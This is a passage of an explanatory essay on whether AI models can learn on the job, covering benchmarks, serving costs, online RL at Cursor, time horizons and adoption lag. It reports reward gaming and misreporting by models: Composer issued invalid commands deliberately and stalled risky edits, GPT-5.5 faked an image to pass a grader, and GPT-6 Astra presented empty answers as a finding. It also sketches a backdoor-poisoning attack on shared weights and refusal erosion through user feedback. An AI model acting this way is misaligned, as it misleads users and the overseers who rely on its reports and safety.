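To test how the model handles facts that go out of date, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from late November 2025 and the first days of each of the next three months. At each stage, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed, and tested it on both changed and unchanged facts. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

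The appendix gives a reason to distrust those numbers: many of the "changes" were reformatted entries or reordered lists. When the researchers filtered these out and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT did no harm to the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. Only SDPO and GRPO clearly beat the original model, scoring about 0.22 against 0.17 at the last stage. The paper also counts the 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, the methods that trained on question-and-answer pairs had no direct way to learn the tested facts. None of the eight methods could search for the answer, though a frozen model with a search tool would be an obvious choice for this job.

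Slow drift was even harder. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Predicting well requires combining many faint signals, some of which stop working when the market changes. GEPA, ACE and GRPO all did badly on future years. GRPO reinforces whichever attempts were right, and a correct share-price prediction is often luck. SDFT reached about 62% on future years, from a baseline near 50%. But the last future-year score can come only from 2020, which had 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct answers. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

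The last test came closest to office work. An agent carried out chains of dependent tasks in a simulated email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised that of Qwen3-8B from zero to 40.0%. Both fell close to zero on ten-step chains. The playbook came from about 30 chains with none set aside for testing, so it may have included advice on the tasks in the test. The smaller model was trained on successful attempts by larger ones, but a leading model in a new job would have no better model to imitate.

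The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change, and that different kinds need different methods. The second conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the first is weaker because all the weight-updating results come from one small model with its reasoning mode switched off. The researchers say that larger or reasoning models might behave differently, and they warn against reading the results as a ranking.

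GRPO's success with changing facts is also less useful at work than it looks, because it depended on eight attempts at the same question. Some work, such as managing an election campaign, can't be repeated that way. Fallah and colleagues excluded GRPO from CLaaS for this reason.

### The price of a personal model

If one of these methods did let the AI editor learn the channel, the producer would need her own version of the model. Patel estimates that running it could cost more than 100 times as much per token as running a shared one.

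The arithmetic depends on how chips generate text. A chip loads weights from memory and multiplies them by the numbers that represent each token, and loading is the slow part. Nvidia's H100 loads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and performs about 990 trillion operations a second. If a weight takes up two bytes, and using it on one token takes one multiplication and one addition, then in the time needed to load a weight the chip could use it on:

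(990 ÷ 2) ÷ (3.35 ÷ 2) ≈ 295 tokens

Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, loading each weight once for all of them. A user served alone gets one token each time the weights are loaded, but pays for a chip that could have produced nearly 300. Real servers produce fewer than that, partly because they also have to read each user's stored keys and values, so a reasonable estimate is that serving a user alone costs 100 or more times as much per token.

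Filling the chip takes even more users if the model is *sparse*, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or one in 18. Each weight is then used for only one in 18 of the tokens in a batch, so an efficient batch needs about 295 × 18, or 5,300, simultaneous requests. Patel's figure is "more than 2,400", roughly what the same calculation gives for a model that uses an eighth of its weights.

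If an hour's work from a shared model cost 50 cents, the same work from a personal one would cost $50 at Patel's rate, about what a skilled person might charge. A large company could avoid this extra cost because its employees and agents would send thousands of requests at once to a single company model. For a small studio, the extra cost of full personal weights might cancel out the savings from using AI.

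Patel applies the estimate only to systems that change the full set of weights. With LoRA, thousands of customers can share the large grids of weights in one batch, each with its own small adapter. The economics of personal learning therefore depend on whether an adapter can hold what a person learns in six months on the job. CLaaS shows that an adapter can hold the lessons of 100 similar scenarios, which is encouraging but far less than a person learns over a career.

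Training is less of an obstacle, at least for small models. Each stage in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used 500 examples and took at most an hour on eight H100s, which would cost up to $24 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. The biologist with her macrophage slides could afford that, but she would also need 500 labelled slides and a person or agent to run the training.

### Products that already learn from use

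Sharing one set of weights among all customers avoids the cost of personal ones, and this is how the clearest existing examples work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the first of them in September 2025. Tab, the code-completion model in Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its training, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

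0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version and collects data for the next one every 1.5 to 2 hours. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that writes and edits whole files. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that by March 2026 Cursor could release new weights about every five hours. Each cycle derives rewards from billions of tokens of user interactions, adjusts all the weights, and checks the result on a set of coding tests before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor's announcement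 of the later Composer 2.5 states that it is built on Kimi K2.5, an existing open model, so such a product does not seem to need a new architecture.

Other cases are either less certain or less relevant. AIgazine reported that xAI's Grok 4.20 improved every week from user feedback during its test period in early 2026, but the report doesn't establish that the weights changed each time. Since 2021, Lyft has used a system that keeps learning which driver to send to which passenger. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, credit the system with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. It isn't a language model, but it shows that learning after release can pay. They also argue that any system should keep learning after release if it still receives a reward signal and the world is too complex for it to master beforehand.

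Cursor's models learn continually, provided that each update preserves their earlier abilities, but what they learn is very different from what a new employee learns. Jackson and colleagues say that their signal is noisy and needs large batches. A billion tokens is about what 10,000 office workers would take in during a day, at an estimated 96,000 tokens each. One programmer's correction hardly affects the total, and if it had a larger effect, it would change the model for everyone. The Composer team was exploring versions for particular organisations, which would be closer to learning a job.

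### Safety tests that expire

A model that changes every five hours needs testing every five hours. Cursor can do this because it releases its updates in batches and mainly needs to know whether the model still writes good code. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires experts to probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests, which they can't do several times a day.

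The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a model's behavior could move away from what tests showed without anyone intending it. In its example, a coding assistant refuses a request for attack code, and the user replies that she is a security professional, which is often true. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it learns over thousands of such exchanges that people who object to a refusal usually deserve help, and it gradually refuses less. It may also learn more about attacks from legitimate discussions of them. A report written before release would not show either change.

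The scenario is hypothetical, but there is evidence for the mechanism behind it. A model's habit of refusing is stored in the same weights as its other abilities, so further training can make it lose that habit just as it can lose any other ability. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark in which training models on a series of new tasks weakened both their safety behaviour and their general ability.

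Proposed remedies include limits on how far a model may drift before it is retested, logs of what it has learned, and separate components for safety and for learning. The Oxford Martin initiative regards none of these as fully developed. Continuous testing could also teach a model to recognise the tests. Patel would replace the single inspection before release with monthly or quarterly ones. These would catch slow erosion, but a model that changed daily would go through 30 to 90 versions between inspections.

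Shared weights also let users tamper with one another's model. Patel worries about *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. For example, an attacker with many accounts could train the model to write insecure code when a file contains a certain unusual phrase, by accepting such code only in those files. Large batches would dilute an attempt to change the model's general behaviour, but they offer less protection against a rare trigger, because honest users would almost never produce examples that contradicted it. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor too, because they would almost never include the trigger.

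A model can learn bad behavior even when every user is honest. Composer's training at first ignored attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the rewards. They had a team to monitor the model's behavior across a whole user population, whereas a studio training its own editor on one producer's reactions would have no such team and only one user to monitor.

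## Can scaling and retraining stand in for learning on the job?

Most models today acquire their skills from a developer that trains one model for everybody. The developer can test each version before release and spread the cost over all its customers, whereas a studio that trains its own AI editor has to monitor it alone. Central training can replace learning on the job only if a developer can teach most of what a job requires in advance and notes can supply the rest.

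### Automation without further progress

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest claim for this approach on Patel's podcast in 2025. He said that even if AI progress stopped completely, we should expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is "sufficiently easy to collect". A developer could, for example, record how accountants reconcile a ledger, pay experts to mark a model's attempts, and train the model with existing methods. The model wouldn't need to learn after release.

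Patel guessed that in the same circumstances less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about jobs, so both could be right if models did most of the tasks in every office and firms used the time saved to take on more work. Neither forecast can be tested as stated, because both assumed that progress would stop and it didn't.

### Amodei's case

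Dario Amodei defended training in advance in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. His view goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He argued there that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of good and varied data, long training, and an objective that a model can keep getting better at. He thinks the results of pretraining have confirmed this and that those of reinforcement learning are now doing the same. He says performance on a wide variety of tasks rises log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score.

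Amodei expects the breadth of training data to matter as much as its quantity. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on text from all over the web and began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. He says reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

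Amodei concedes that models need far more data than people, and calls this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A network starts with random weights, whereas evolution has given a newborn's brain a lot of structure. He therefore places training between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning. The comparison makes the amount of data less surprising, but it doesn't address Sutskever's point that evolution can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or programming.

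In the interview section "Is continual learning necessary?", Patel asked Amodei about his video editor. Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model would do the editor's job by researching it: looking at earlier interviews, reading what people had written about them online, questioning Patel and his staff, and studying past edits. He named reliable computer use as the main obstacle. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, models' scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

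Patel objected that better computer use wouldn't solve his problem. He rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for finding clips, up from five the previous June, but he still couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. The gain came from newer models rather than from his corrections.

Amodei replied that programmers using Claude Code seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought programming was a special case, because a codebase stores much of what earlier programmers learned. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if a model can read the codebase and know what a new programmer would need six months to learn, context has replaced learning on the job. That is a good reply for programming, but it doesn't answer Patel's point about other work, because a studio's past edits record what its editors did but often omit why.

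Amodei then argued more generally that training before release gives models much broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning works like human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can hold days of human learning. He thinks the two together might be enough for his "country of geniuses in a data center", though there may be gaps. He is more confident that they are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue.

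He also expects context windows to grow. Patel pointed out that they lengthened quickly until 2023 and have stayed in roughly the same range since, and that people report worse results when the windows are very full. Amodei regards these as engineering problems. A model may do badly on long inputs because its developer trained it on shorter ones, and serving long inputs takes a lot of memory. Reading them also costs money. At the price of $8 per million input tokens in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reading the 12 million tokens that an office worker might take in over six months would cost $96, before any discount for stored text. An employer could easily pay that once, but not for every small question.

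Amodei therefore denies claim B fairly directly and claim A more tentatively. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within one or two years. He gave roughly even odds that an AI editor as good as a human with six months in the job would arrive within one to three years (early 2027 to early 2029). Patel's even-odds date was 2032.

Amodei's own doubts are about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel, planning a mission to Mars or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Patel saw this emphasis on checking as a sign that models don't really generalise, since people also get good at work that is hard to check. Amodei said that models trained on checkable tasks were already getting substantially better at hard-to-check ones.

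An MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), gives him some support. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of models' work on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. The researchers found that models had improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. Such jumps would be more likely if developers were only adding skills one at a time. But a developer that buys training data for hundreds of occupations at once could also produce broad improvement, so the pattern doesn't prove that skills transfer.

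### Retraining every week

A developer could also keep replacing the model with versions that have trained on recent work. In a reply to Patel's June essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described this process in *AI 2027*. Every week, and eventually every day, the developer trains the model further on new data, increasingly from real jobs. He called the first version of the process "janky" and imagined better methods replacing it within the year.

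For the AI editor, Monday's correction would go into the next training run, and the following Monday's version might open clips properly without a note. Until then, the editor would still need the note. A delay of a few days matters little in a job that takes a person months to learn.

Dilution is a bigger problem, as it is for Cursor. One producer's remark would either be outweighed by everybody else's or change other customers' clips too. Shared retraining is much better at teaching what many workplaces have in common. A model could learn from thousands of editing jobs what producers usually object to and what to ask a new producer on the first morning.

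Patel expects diminishing returns from pooling what copies of an AI learn on the job. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn anything very important that the others had missed. This suggests that a developer could pick up the common part of consulting fairly quickly, and might not need many jobs to do it. Pooling would not help with the habits of a single client, whom perhaps only one copy has served.

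### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025 Patel argued that AI labs' heavy spending on practice environments for tools such as Excel is hard to reconcile with the belief that general AI is close. People don't have to practise every program they might ever use before they start work. If models will soon learn on the job by themselves, he reasoned, there is no point in teaching them such skills beforehand, and if they won't, general AI is not imminent.

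Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares current AI training to the expert systems of earlier decades. Programmers tried to write down experts' reasoning as rules, and laboratories now pay doctors and academics to produce examples of it for models to imitate. Millidge concluded that models still lack a critical core of learning, and moved his forecasts somewhat later. Patel's clearest example is robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work. Yet developers still collect data from a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

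Amodei answers that Anthropic doesn't intend to cover every skill. It uses many environments for the same reason that GPT-2's developers used many kinds of text, so that the model can handle tasks it hasn't practised. On this account, an Excel exercise is worth buying even if the model never opens Excel again. The answer is coherent, and it can be tested. If it is right, each new kind of work should need fewer exercises as training broadens, and developers should eventually buy fewer of them for ordinary office software.

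A second answer is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. The dilemma also depends on what "soon" means. A laboratory that expected human-like learning in three years could still profit from Excel environments in the meantime, so its spending on them would be weak evidence of its real forecast.

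### When is it worth teaching a skill in advance?

The second answer can be written as a rule. Training a skill centrally pays when:

N × s × T > C

N is the number of users, s is how much the skill saves each user per year, T is the number of years the skill stays useful, and C is the cost of training it. The saving has to be measured against the next best option, which may be a frozen model with a good set of notes.

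Suppose 50 million people use a model for spreadsheets, better spreadsheet skills save each of them $10 a year, and the skills stay useful for two years. The total benefit is $1 billion. A developer might buy 5,000 practice tasks at $2,000 each, the top of the usual range, and spend another $40 million on computing power and staff. The total cost is $50 million, so the training would break even with 2.5 million users. These figures are illustrative, but the benefit would still exceed the cost if either total were off by a factor of ten.

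The biologist needs to tell macrophages from similar dots on her laboratory's slides. Suppose, again for illustration, that an automatic classifier would save the laboratory $5,000 a year for two years, and that a specialist would charge $40,000 to build it. With only one user, the classifier would save $10,000 in total, so training it would lose $30,000. It would break even if four laboratories used it and all prepared their slides in exactly the same way.

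The same arithmetic makes Bricken's plan look affordable. Building 1,000 practice tasks for each of the 6,000 job tasks in the MIT study, at $2,000 per practice task, would cost a developer $12 billion. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so the plan would pay for itself if it saved about a thousandth of their wages for one year. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop developers from teaching models the common part of office work, though some of those tasks may be hard to grade however much developers spend.

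The rule also weakens the first half of Patel's dilemma. If models could already learn on the job, and each user lost $5 to clumsy spreadsheets while their copy was learning, 50 million users would lose $250 million, five times the cost of teaching the skill beforehand. Human employers similarly hire people who have been to school. However, if the copies could pool what they learned, only the first few thousand users would get clumsy spreadsheets, and central training would lose most of its advantage.

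### When AI builds the training

C could also fall. In September, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described that model as an AI engineer that a customer can hire for less than $6 an hour. Its testers had used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, and found that the model could help choose and train other models, label data, and find faults in the systems it had set up. It could also ask a person to label some examples, then use those labels to choose which examples to ask about next.

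With such an agent, the biologist's classifier might cost far less. Suppose she labels 500 slides at 30 seconds each, which takes a little over four hours and costs $208 at $50 an hour. Twenty hours of the agent's work costs $120, and an hour on eight rented chips costs $24. The total is about $350, against a benefit of $10,000, so the laboratory should now go ahead even though it is still the only user.

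At that price, training would be worth the cost for any task that takes more than about two minutes of the biologist's time each working day for a year. A task that lasts only a week would have to take almost an hour and a half a day, and most don't. So cheap training could handle a good deal of the local work that stays the same for long enough, but much less of the work that changes from day to day.

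More than half of the $350 is the biologist's own time, so making the agent free would save less than making it learn from fewer slides. A human assistant might need only 20 examples and a short explanation, which would take the biologist about ten minutes. Even after AI has taken over the engineering, sample efficiency still limits how low the cost can go.

Somebody must also notice that the task needs a classifier and check that the classifier works. If the agent did all this on its own whenever it encountered an unfamiliar task, it would be hard to call the result an alternative to learning on the job. The laboratory would have a system whose weights changed after deployment because of the work it did there, which is most of what Patel asks for.

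### Longer tasks

Frozen models have become much more capable since Patel published his first essay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with *time horizons*. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

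Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days. If the trend continued, horizons would reach a 40-hour week in early 2027 and six months of full-time work around the middle of 2028. Extrapolating that far is risky, but early 2027 is close, and Patel gave even odds that AI could handle a week-long tax project by 2028.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so it doesn't look like an artefact of the scale. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under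 every variation he tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

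The gap is wider inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well models do the work of the companies' own employees. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived those estimates from models' general test scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large. Missing local knowledge, vague instructions and results that are hard to check could each explain part of the gap, but the ratio alone can't distinguish among these causes.

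### Ord's millionfold increase

If progress depends on more and more reinforcement learning, it may become too expensive to continue. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made an estimate from published charts of OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series. Ord estimated that to get a gain comparable to one GPT generation, developers would need "something like a 1,000,000x scale-up" in the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

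Ord and Amodei could both be right about the shape of the curve. When performance rises log-linearly, each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, and a millionfold increase is six tenfold increases. They disagree about how much each tenfold increase improves performance. Patel says the computing power used to train leading systems grows more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, a millionfold increase would take ten years. The computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow faster than that while it was a small part of training, but not once it took up most of the budget.

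The first evidence fitted Ord's estimate quite well. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Instead, he saw somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps. METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but they doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

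Progress has since sped up further, with a doubling time of about 110 days. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns.

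These results count against the pessimistic conclusion many people drew from Ord's number, that progress would slow because nobody could afford the next step. They don't test the number itself, which may have been accurate for methods that developers no longer use. Ord was estimating the gain from more reinforcement learning of the kind OpenAI was then doing, and developers have since improved their data, methods and pretrained models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

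### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests models on a wider range of work than METR does. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* values the projects at more than $140,000 in total. According to Scale AI, one of the two organisations that created the index, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

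When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, roughly twice the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the earlier improvement came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work before delivery. But no model learned anything lasting from one project to the next, so the gains are strong evidence that training before release can make frozen models much more capable.

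Success at these rates is still expensive. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with a median price of $200 and an average of about $580. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360. A client would also have to pay somebody to pick out the good work.

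The index is another reason not to treat 27 hours as a general measure, because models do no worse on these projects when the work takes people longer. The Center for AI Safety reports that agents can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

It also shows how difficult grading can be. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. On GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9% of the work, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D file. Reinforcement learning also needs a grader, and a model trained against this one would learn to produce more fakes. OpenAI's GDPval, another test of economically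 valuable work, has a milder form of this problem. Its automated grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession. Clients already give freelance projects to strangers. The brief and the files contain most of what the freelancer needs to know, and clients don't expect the freelancer to have spent six months at the firm. When a model fails at such a project, the most likely cause is a lack of skill, which better training may well fix. Even a perfect score wouldn't answer Patel's question about the editor.

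Epoch AI came closer to that question by testing models on work its own staff do regularly. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, and worse on judgement and on picking up patterns from examples. For instance, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

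That failure looks like the one Patel described, because the lesson was in the context and the model didn't absorb it. But other failures had little to do with local knowledge. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the empty answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A competent researcher would have spotted the mistake on their first day at Epoch.

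In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The one exception to the general pattern in the original tests was a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues had dropped because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

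## Is missing learning or slow adoption holding the effects back?

Epoch AI tested the newest models on its own work and changed a procedure to use them, but most employers have done neither. So AI could be having little effect on the wider economy because models can't do the work, or because firms haven't yet arranged for them to do it. Patel blames the models, above all their inability to learn on the job, while others think organisations are slow to change.

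### Small effects so far

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. A smaller share of businesses used it. In December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US firms used AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. These figures count each firm equally, regardless of how many people it employs.

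In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Models improved greatly over the same period, so a general lack of ability is unlikely to be the only thing holding the other firms back. Missing learning and slow adoption could both still explain the flat share, because the new models still don't learn on the job and the firms still have their old procedures. But the share only counts companies that report an effect, so it doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that already had one.

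AI's clearest effect on the economy so far has come from building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the boom in data centres. He estimates that the building itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment, and that the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%. These effects come from spending, so a boom in building anything else would have the same kind of effects. He sees only "debatable and not large" signs of an effect on productivity.

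Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which they mostly finished in June. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on the labour market were small and somewhat mixed. Productivity growth had picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated generative AI.

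Figures this small are consistent with sizeable gains among the people who use AI most. If the 16% who use it daily got 10% more done, and nobody else gained anything, national output per hour would rise by 1.6%. Over the four years since ChatGPT came out, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in the statistics.

### Patel's comparison with hiring

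Patel calls adoption lag "cope" because, if models were really like human workers, firms should find them easier to take on than people, whom they hire all the time. An employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Patel argues that a firm could test one AI model and then run as many copies as it liked. Each copy could read the company's messages and files in minutes and acquire whatever the other copies had learned.

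He quotes Steven Byrnes, who says people who expect AI to spread slowly should ask how skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into the economy immediately. Byrnes says a general AI could do whatever those immigrants do to fit in.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks today's models are already as capable as human workers and just haven't been widely adopted, but few of Patel's serious opponents think that. Amodei told Patel that he doesn't believe "we're basically at AGI", and that if his country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. He and Patel agree that some ability is missing, but disagree about how much the existing abilities could achieve once firms had adapted to them. The comparison with hiring doesn't address that disagreement.

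It also doesn't identify learning as the missing ability. GPT-6 Astra failed at ordinary care when it gave Epoch AI a set of empty answers as a finding. Patel himself offers another explanation for low revenue. In knowledge work, he says, the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value, while all copies of a model are about equally good. A model that matched the median worker would therefore earn much less than its rank suggests, even if it learned on the job as the median worker does.

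Immigrants are also an imperfect comparison. They take jobs designed for people, with a manager, a password, a contract and legal responsibility for mistakes. A firm has to invent the equivalents for an AI agent. Some immigrants also take time to fit in. A doctor who moves to the United States, for example, usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she can practise.

Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that employers invest far more in people than they have ever invested in a model. In many jobs a new employee costs more than they bring in for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and around four more of residency, which loses money for the hospital. Mowshowitz accepts an estimate from Claude that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning on the job.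 He thinks it would be a "different ballgame" if a firm invested on that scale in one specialised model. This is a fair objection to comparing a trained employee with a model that has had no training for the job. But somebody has to build that training for the model, whereas a human trainee does most of the learning herself. The biologist ran into this difficulty with her slides.

### Dynamos and security reviews

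The usual historical example of adoption lag is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

The early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Factory owners no longer had to crowd machines around a shaft, so they could build on a single storey, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s,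 about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

Electric motors raised productivity across the economy without improving through use, because people learned to rebuild the work around them. This is a real problem for claim B at the lower rungs of the ladder. The example doesn't apply to the fourth rung, because nobody expected a motor to do the foreman's job.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why productivity may even appear to fall while firms reorganize. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $20 million of services a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, and sales drop to $18 million. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but official statistics mostly don't count them as output, so measured output per worker falls 10%. The next year all 100 are back at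 their normal work and sales reach $21 million. Measured output per worker rises 17%, although it is only 5% higher than before the redesign.

The three economists used stock-market values to estimate how much of this hidden investment had accompanied computers. Once they included it, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. The J-curve is hard to apply to AI because a technology that will never pay off looks the same at first, with firms spending money while output stays flat. Share prices can't distinguish the two cases early, because they reflect what investors expect.

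The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and changing organisations, habits and laws so that people can use the products widely. They expect the last stage to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, learning after deployment would not remove the delay and might lengthen it. For example, a hospital that takes two years to approve a model with fixed weights would have more to worry about if the weights changed every night.

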